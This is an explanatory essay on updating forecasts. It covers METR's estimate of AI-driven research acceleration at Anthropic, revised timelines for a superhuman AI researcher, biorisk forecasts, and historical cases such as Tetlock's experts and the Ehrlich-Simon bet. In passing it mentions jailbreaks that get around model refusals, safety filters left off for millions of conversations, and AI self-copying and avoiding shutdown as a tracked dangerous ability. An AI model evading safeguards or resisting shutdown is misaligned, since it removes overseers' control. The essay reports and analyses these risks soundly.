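The estimate depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training finished between July and October. thezvi thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and one breakthrough adds another 13. That year's gain is 28 points, about 1.9 times the usual, but the next year's could be 15 again. The unreleased models' scores count against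 this explanation because they kept rising quickly after the jump.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. People still did most of the research, using AI as an assistant.

In informal polls, staff reported being about 12 times as productively employed with the latest internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. For example, if progress grew with the square root of researchers' productivity, researchers would have to be 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

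### Filtering the simulations

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's two estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged that reality was behind the scenario.

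The result was very unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The model runs many simulations with different parameter values, and they responded by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

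Filtering is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule when the observation is precise and the model is sound. Neither is certain here. In this invented example, the model allows three possible speed-ups, and METR's estimate comes out near 1.7:

| True speed-up from AI | Probability before | Chance of an estimate near 1.7 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 70% | 10% | 42% |
| 1.4 | 26% | 30% | 46% |
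| 1.7 or more | 4% | 50% | 12% |

The third row's probability has risen only from 4% to 12%, but a filter would discard the first two rows and treat the third as certain. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 10% in the first row, 25% in the second and 90% in the third. Bayes' rule raises the overall chance from 17% to 26%, while the filter raises it to 90%. With a more precise measurement (chances of 1%, 5% and 50% in the third column), Bayes' rule would raise the overall chance to 55%.

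Relying on the model's 4%, as that calculation does, may also be a mistake. Suppose an onlooker was 80% confident in the model, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 30% chance of an estimate like METR's. After seeing the estimate, she should be only 35% confident in the model. Filtering doesn't account for this doubt, because the runs that survive still use the model's equations. If the real cause is something the equations leave out, the runs that survive will be those whose parameter values happen to produce a similar effect, and those values will then determine the forecast.

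The forecast dates depend on the choice of filter. In one of their own checks, the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates moved later. Without this condition, many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating faster, which made the median date earlier. More conditions of this kind would make the forecast more credible, but few runs may meet them if November's result was nearly impossible under the model.

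They didn't rely on filtering alone. They also extrapolated several trends, including progress in research taste, which is skill at choosing what to investigate:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
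| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, and Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts would arrive before 2028.

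The simple trends are a better argument for 2027 than the filtered model, since most of them point to that year without the model. But they share evidence, as the August methods did. The last two rely on Anthropic's ratings of its own research and on its employees' reports, and the December date in the third depends on those reports being accurate.

The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and asked readers to report errors. They explored why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. As recently as August, Lifland had said that his more cautious date of 2030 looked more accurate than the 2025 model's original medians. If the 2027 date is right, those medians may turn out to be better than his, but that wouldn't vindicate the reasoning that titotal criticised.

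### Objections to the November update

AI may account for less of the acceleration than METR's figure of 80%. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for half of the current acceleration, it contributes a 1.45-fold speed-up instead of a 1.7-fold one. This difference affects the forecast because better AI can speed up research again, while a one-off improvement in training methods can't.

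The baseline may also be too low. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. If the normal rate is 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.6. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. In its other tests that month, AI systems did worse on tasks that need judgement, which make up much of the work a superhuman AI researcher would have to do. But METR said its estimate could prove too low for the future if companies automate more of their research.

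Some observers think the forecasters overreacted. In a later post, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought the forecasters should have revised their timelines earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. Both criticisms could be right, because a forecaster can underreact to a series of weak signals and then overreact to a striking one. The published medians can't show whether that happened here, particularly because the milestone and the conditions changed between forecasts.

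Readers can't see most of the evidence, and this is the hardest objection to answer. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points and that the redactions kept them from giving more detailed estimates. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

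Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. In METR's favour, thezvi notes that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming their own view. They also criticised Anthropic. After comparing the company's public risk report from August with a private version, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

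Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a plausible reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold the index's yearly growth rates or how METR arrived at 80%.

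Two other sources could reduce dependence on this one report. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems under a separate arrangement. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish also said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. That analysis wouldn't be independent, but it could include the figures forecasters need to replace the 80% with their own estimate.

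## Revising estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

After moving their AI timelines earlier in November 2026, forecasters still had to decide how much more likely a catastrophe had become. As with the tournament's AI questions, a forecaster has to separate the chance that dangerous AI arrives from the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Safeguards add a third term, so she can write the risk by a given date as a product:

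risk = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival, no safeguards) × share of the danger that safeguards leave

Here P(arrival) is the chance that AI reaches the dangerous capability by that date. She has to separately add the risk of any catastrophe that could happen without that capability.

Suppose she puts the three terms at 40%, 5% and 50%, which gives a risk of 1%. Then she learns that progress is faster than she thought and raises her estimate of the chance of arrival to 80%. If nothing else changes, the risk doubles to 2%. But governments might respond with better safeguards that leave only 25% of the danger, which would bring the risk back to 1%. Or the capability might arrive before the safeguards are ready, leaving 75% of the danger and a risk of 3%.

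If a forecaster already gave arrival a 90% chance, faster progress can raise that term only to 100%. Her risk estimate can then rise by at most a ninth, unless the earlier date also changes the other two terms.

| Term | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Test scores, time horizons, the measured speed of AI research |
| Catastrophe after arrival | Experiments on what people can do with AI help, incidents, arguments about the goals AI systems will have |
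| Safeguards | Tests of filters and security, disclosed failures, new laws |

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how language models could change the risk of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The panel had 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any condition and then under various assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

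| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block jailbreaks and the law requires makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals.)

Most survey participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* specifies that the condition was such a result in the first quarter of 2026, so o3 met it about a year early.

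Taken at face value, the medians imply that the experts should have raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 5. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 14% instead of 3%.

A revision this large makes sense only if the result was a surprise. For a single forecaster who held both medians,

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

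where p is the chance she gave to AI passing the test in time and r is the risk if it didn't. Because r can't be negative, p can't be above 20%. If p was 5%, r was 0.24%.

But medians can exaggerate how much individuals would revise their estimates. Suppose three experts have baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and would raise them to 1.5%, 0.4% and 3% if AI passed the test. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although two of the three experts raise their estimates by half or less.

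The increase also reflects more than the ability the test measures. An expert who learns that AI reached this level five years early will probably expect other dangerous abilities to come early too. A company that stopped its model from answering virology questions would therefore remove only part of the extra 1.2 percentage points.

The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of safeguards. The two measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline, or 89%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both measures will be in place and working, and expects no protection otherwise, should put the risk at about 0.8%.

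Failures in existing safeguards are evidence about that chance. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 the company disclosed that the filters hadn't run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. It is a reason to assume that safeguards reduce risk by less, whatever the models can do.

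### A trial with 153 novices

A model can do well on a written test without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that represent parts of the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was success on all three core tasks.

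| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Success rate that the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial still provides weak evidence against the hypothesis that language models double the success rate, and somewhat better evidence against a tripling. If we give each hypothesis the underlying success rate that best fits the data, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as probable if the models make no difference as they are if the models double the rate, and about 7 times as probable as they are if the models triple it.

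Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that uplift, here the ratio of success rates with and without AI, was about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect was positive. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Participants with language models also got further through the steps of the tasks, though they didn't finish more often.

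These results concern only part of the second term of the product. They test whether AI helps novices with separate practical tasks, but not whether it helps trained scientists or whether a novice could obtain the materials and carry out a whole project. They also don't test safeguards, because the models ran without their safety filters.

The models are also now old. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them only in the last weeks of the trial, which ended on 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Later models could help more, and so could practice in using them, since 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image for analysis.

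Results on computer-based tasks look very different from the trial's. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level when they had AI help. Both findings can be right, so forecasters who start from computer-based results need a separate estimate of how much of the gain carries over to practical work. The trial provides such an estimate for mid-2025.

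### How the biological forecasts moved

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's main outcome before they knew it. Their median forecast was that 27% of participants with language models would succeed, and 12% of those without. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues consider the ranking of the groups robust.

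AI passed the written virology test years earlier than most of the first panel expected, which is a reason to raise the estimated risk. But it then helped beginners less than the second panel expected, which is a reason to lower it.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

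Neither median is close to the 1.5% that the first panel's conditional forecasts implied. The second panel gave its first answers after o3 had passed the virology test, and its question covered more kinds of outbreak, so a median of at least 1.5% would have been consistent with those forecasts. But the second panel was made up of different people, and some may not have known about o3's result or may have expected safeguards to work. The first panel may also have overestimated how much a test score would change their minds. Asking the original 68 people again would help distinguish between these explanations.

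The second panel said in advance how it would respond to stronger evidence. The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with newer models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. They thought such results unlikely. After seeing the first trial, they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A new trial could test these predicted success rates long before anyone knows whether an epidemic will happen, and the forecasters would find it hard to dismiss the result because they had already said how it would affect their risk estimates.

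### Extinction by 2100

The same institute's 2022 tournament asked about much larger disasters. It counted an event as a catastrophe if at least a tenth of humanity died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes combined:

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
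| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%.

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. As the earlier scores showed, neither side was more accurate in its short-run forecasts. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile civilisation is, and new AI benchmark scores have little bearing on that.

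Anyone who repeats these questions should keep the wording the same. Another reader pointed out that in a related survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but was probably smaller for tournament participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability. Even a much smaller effect could look like a real change of opinion if a later survey switched formats.

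### Why the two camps stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The worried group were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

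| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. Both groups were nearly certain that it would arrive this century. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing the second row by the third gives the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI arrives. This is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics, a difference of a factor of about 170. Proof that powerful AI will arrive before 2100 would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

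An earlier date for powerful AI could still matter to the sceptics. But evidence of a short interval between powerful AI and AI that dominates the world should affect them more, because they expected that interval to last centuries. METR's finding that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic is some evidence that the interval will be short. Research speed reveals little, however, about the groups' other disagreements, which were about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

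Differences in outlook probably explain the gap better than lack of effort does. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many less intelligent species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

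Over a longer period, the groups' forecasts were much closer. The concerned group put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe harm included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics also didn't find a low percentage reassuring, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk".

The participants looked for cruxes, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

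Good cruxes are rare partly because the gap between two forecasters will shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree on that, neither can expect the gap to shrink, because a rational forecaster doesn't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average. Suppose the concerned forecaster gives "yes" an 80% chance and would move from a 25% risk of catastrophe to 29% after a "yes" or 9% after a "no". The sceptic gives "yes" a 20% chance and would move from 0.1% to 0.4% after a "yes" or 0.025% after a "no". A "yes" would widen the gap from about 25 points to nearly 29, while a "no" would cut it to 9. An onlooker who thinks the two answers equally likely would expect an average gap of about 19 points. The institute found no 2030 question that did nearly as well.

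Some participants did lower their estimates, for reasons other than slower progress. GPT-4, a more capable model than its predecessors, had come out shortly before the project began. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after its release, which they thought made safeguards more likely.

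### A low risk and a disputed warning threshold

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave two judgements that are easy to confuse. The company considered the chance of catastrophe from AI that automates research to be low for its models as of 15 July. It also said it didn't believe its models had reached an early warning threshold in its safety policy. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one.

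In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of catastrophe from a set of models at 0.1% if they haven't crossed the threshold and 0.5% if they have. If she raises her estimate of the chance that they crossed it from 10% to 50%, her estimate of the overall risk rises from 0.14% to 0.3%, and she could reasonably call both figures low.

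The threshold still matters because Anthropic has tied preparations to it. By that point, the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. If it recognises the crossing late, those safeguards may also come late, and the third term of the product will be higher than necessary. Late recognition is a real possibility because the threshold is defined by pace, and a company needs months of data to distinguish a lasting acceleration from one unusually good model.

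METR's agreement about risk covers the July models and can't be extended to later ones. METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled was for October. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already looked crossed. Her claim is stronger than the review's "plausible" and concerns the situation several months later.

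According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redactions keep outsiders from checking most of the evidence. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web). "Low" is as vague as the IPCC's "very high", and without numbers, readers can't tell whether the estimate rose by half or tenfold.

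## Responding when a forecast has weakened

When evidence weakens a forecast, the forecaster can lower her probability or argue that the forecast was sound and something else went wrong. That argument is sometimes correct, so a checker needs ways to tell a good explanation from an excuse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied both responses in a project that followed political and economic experts for almost 20 years, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

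### How Tetlock's experts responded

Each expert gave probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to Collins's summary of the book, *Expert Political judgment*, they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome one chance in three. They were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

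For some questions, Tetlock also asked how likely each outcome would be if the expert's own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. That gave him a likelihood ratio, from which he could calculate how far each expert should move once the outcome was known. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and criticise their own. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, gives the results:

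| Share of the required change that experts made | Hedgehogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| After a wrong forecast | 19% | 59% |
| After a correct forecast | 80% | 60% |

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her theory. One of its predictions comes true, with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the theory's favour, and then another fails, with a ratio of 3 against it. The two results cancel, so she should still be 80% confident. If she updates like the average hedgehog, she ends at 87%, and if she updates like the average fox, she ends at 77%. A hedgehog can therefore grow steadily more confident even if her predictions fail as often as they succeed.

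Tetlock listed seven defences that experts used when their forecasts failed. The experts said that the conditions for the forecast hadn't been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the event nearly happened, that only the timing was off, that such things can't be predicted, that it was the right mistake to make, or that they were unlucky. Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, and LeCompte reports that only implausibly large credits raised the hedgehogs' scores to match the foxes'.

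### When each defence is legitimate

"Only the timing was off" is a fair defence if the original forecast left room for a later date. Here are two invented forecasters, and what each should believe if 2030 ends without the event:

| | By the end of 2030 | Later | Never | "Never", after a quiet 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Second forecaster | 95% | 3% | 2% | 40% |

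Both forecasters can say that the event may still come. But the second was nearly certain of the date, so her probability that she was wrong altogether has to rise twentyfold. A checker can test the defence by asking for a new deadline and the probability that the event will happen by then, and scoring that forecast. The scoring may take a while. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons that Tetlock's project collected in 1988 and 1997, and some of those questions could not be fully resolved until 2022.

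A forecaster who says that an event nearly happened needs a record of how close it came. In 1995, Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had given independence a 60% chance could reasonably say that her forecast wasn't foolish. But the result supports a 40% forecast equally well, and it does little to defend one of 99%. A checker can ask whether the forecaster named the signs of a close call in advance, and whether she would accept the same defence from a rival, since Tetlock's experts often wouldn't.

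A forecaster can legitimately defend a forecast by saying that its conditions were not met, provided they stated those conditions beforehand. This defense also covers self-defeating forecasts, which lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. A checker can test the defense by rerunning the model with the conditions that actually occurred, as Rice and colleagues did for COVID-19.

Bad luck is the easiest defence to test, given enough forecasts. An expert who makes 20 independent forecasts with 90% confidence should expect two misses. At the error rate Tetlock found, she would have six, and a well-calibrated forecaster has only about a 1% chance of missing six or more.

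Finally, calling a forecast "the right mistake" can justify the advice based on it, but not the probability it gave. If a precaution took little money or effort and the danger was serious, recommending it may have been sensible even though nothing happened, but that doesn't mean it was accurate to call the danger certain.

### The famines in The Population Bomb

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He declared the battle to feed humanity already lost and said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

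Famines killed perhaps a few million people in the 1970s, in countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but the world's death rate fell from roughly 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to roughly 10 in the mid-1980s. Farmers had begun planting high-yield wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1967 and 1972.

Ehrlich ruled out the defence that these crops averted the catastrophe when he wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Defending the forecast by counting deaths from diseases that hunger makes worse, which far outnumber deaths in famines, would change the definition of the event after the fact. The overall death rate also includes those deaths.

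In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich conceded that the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which were stories about possible futures, had been far off, especially in their timing, and that they had underestimated the world's resilience. They pointed out that the book had said the scenarios weren't predictions. They also suggested that its worst flaw may have been too much optimism, and judged its basic message even more important than in 1968.

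The point about scenarios is fair, but it doesn't apply to the opening claim about mass starvation, which had a date and no conditions. The basic message, that a growing population strains the environment, is much broader and could be true even though the famine forecast was false. Still, the failed forecast should lower confidence in Ehrlich's account of how food production responds to demand, and in any later forecast that relies on it.

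### The wager with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought people would find ways around shortages, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and they put $200 on each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon $576.

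A fall of $576 from $1,000 sounds like 58%, but *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the fall at 36%. The $576 is consistent with that if it is in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so the original $1,000 was worth about $1,580 by 1990, and $576 is 36% of that. The prices of the individual metals support this reading. Copper fell by only about a fifth, and nickel and chromium hardly fell at all, so the total couldn't have fallen by 58% even if tin and tungsten had become free.

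When Ehrlich lost the bet, many people took it as proof that resources weren't running out. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1997 to see how much the result depended on the decade. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average return of 10.5%, and 59% of the 25-year bets. The 1980s were among the 15 worst ten-year periods for him.

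Ehrlich's majority is weaker evidence than it looks because the periods overlap. The 108 years of prices contain only about ten separate decades, and ten fair coin tosses often give at least 60% heads. Our World in Data scored each metal separately and found that each man would have won about half the time. The two methods can disagree because one big rise can outweigh several falls. If one metal doubles in price and the other four fall by 20%, Simon wins four of the five separate bets, but the basket rises by 4%, so Ehrlich wins the bet on the basket.

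The starting year also changes the result over longer periods. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner leaves out tungsten and finds that only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, after inflation. Compared with 1900, only copper and nickel cost less.

The Our World in Data article still sides with Simon, because real metal prices have stayed roughly level for more than a century even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This is better evidence than the bet, which covered only one decade, but Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects to using prices at all, because they reflect how scarce a resource is relative to others, not how much is left in total. In any case, metal prices have little bearing on whether people will starve, so Ehrlich's loss added little to the evidence against the famine forecast.

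People on both sides of environmental debates have blamed luck for losing bets. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, recalls that the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a man named Ellsaesser when 1990 set a temperature record. Ellsaesser paid and said, "I think he lucked out." One warm year is weak evidence of a trend, and so is one decade of metal prices, which Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich bet on. If each pair had agreed beforehand how much the result would change their minds, they would have seen that they were betting on the wrong thing.

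### Corrected claims that people keep using

Scientists often go on citing a paper after its retraction. In a 2021 study, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers citing work that had already been retracted, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. In an earlier study, Schneider and other colleagues tracked citations of a fabricated 2005 clinical trial that the journal retracted in 2008. Researchers were still citing it 11 years later, and 96% of the papers that cited it after it was retracted didn't mention the retraction.

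Some researchers who cited the Kotz study after its retraction may have used a detail that the retraction didn't affect. Others probably copied the reference from an older paper or used a saved copy without the notice. Retracting a study also doesn't change the papers that already cite it, so readers can still get the Kotz study's numbers from those papers.

People can keep relying on information after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction came with another cause for the fire, such as arson.

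Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies in 2020 and found that corrections removed most, but not all, of the influence of false information. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source, and worse when they came late or people had heard the false claim many times. A forecaster's own prompt correction should therefore work better than one from her critics.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous study of failed predictions, has been challenged. In it, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. The researchers reported that when neither came, the members kept their beliefs and began trying to convert others. The book became classic evidence for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that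 conflict with each other or with one's actions.

In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive and concluded that the book's central claims were false. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date and broke up soon after it. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken, for example, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the events he was there to observe. Other historians may read the papers differently, and Martin went on teaching about messages from space for decades. But the interference alone makes the group poor evidence of how believers behave when left to themselves.

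Discarding the book as evidence doesn't show that people readily accept failure. Tetlock studied different people with a different method, and LeCompte notes that some of Tetlock's hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

### When a lower probability should change a decision

A precaution that costs 1 unit and fully prevents a loss of 50 units is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1/50, or 2%.

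| Probability | Expected loss without the precaution | Cost of the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | Act |
| 4% | 2 | 1 | Act |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | Don't act |

A fall from 10% to 4% is a large revision, but it doesn't change the decision, while a further fall to 1% does. The first revision can still matter if money is short, because it reduces the expected gain from acting from 4 units to 1, and another project may now be a better use of the money. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold for acting rises to 4%, so the first revision is enough to bring the forecast down to the threshold.

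A precaution can be worth continuing at a much lower probability than would justify starting it. Once a town has built a sea wall, the only remaining cost is upkeep. If that upkeep costs 0.1, the wall is worth keeping at any probability above 0.2%, so a fall to 1% is no reason to abandon it.

People sometimes respond to a weakened forecast by waiting for better evidence. Suppose the probability is now 4%, and a one-year study will show whether it is really 10% (one chance in three) or 1% (two in three). Acting now costs 1. Someone who waits will pay for the precaution only if the answer is 10%, and will otherwise accept an expected loss of 0.5. If nothing can go wrong during the year, the average cost of waiting is

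1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.67

So waiting saves a third of a unit, but the saving disappears if about a fifth of the total risk falls within that year, or if the precaution will cost twice as much by the end of the year. Waiting is also pointless if no likely result would change the decision. For example, a study might only be able to move the probability to 3% or 5%, and the precaution is worth taking at both.

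Two people can disagree about a risk and still agree on what to do. The tournament's superforecasters put human extinction by 2100 at 1% and its experts at 6%. At either figure, a measure that would fully prevent it is worth taking if it costs less than 1% of what they think is at stake.

### What a public revision should state

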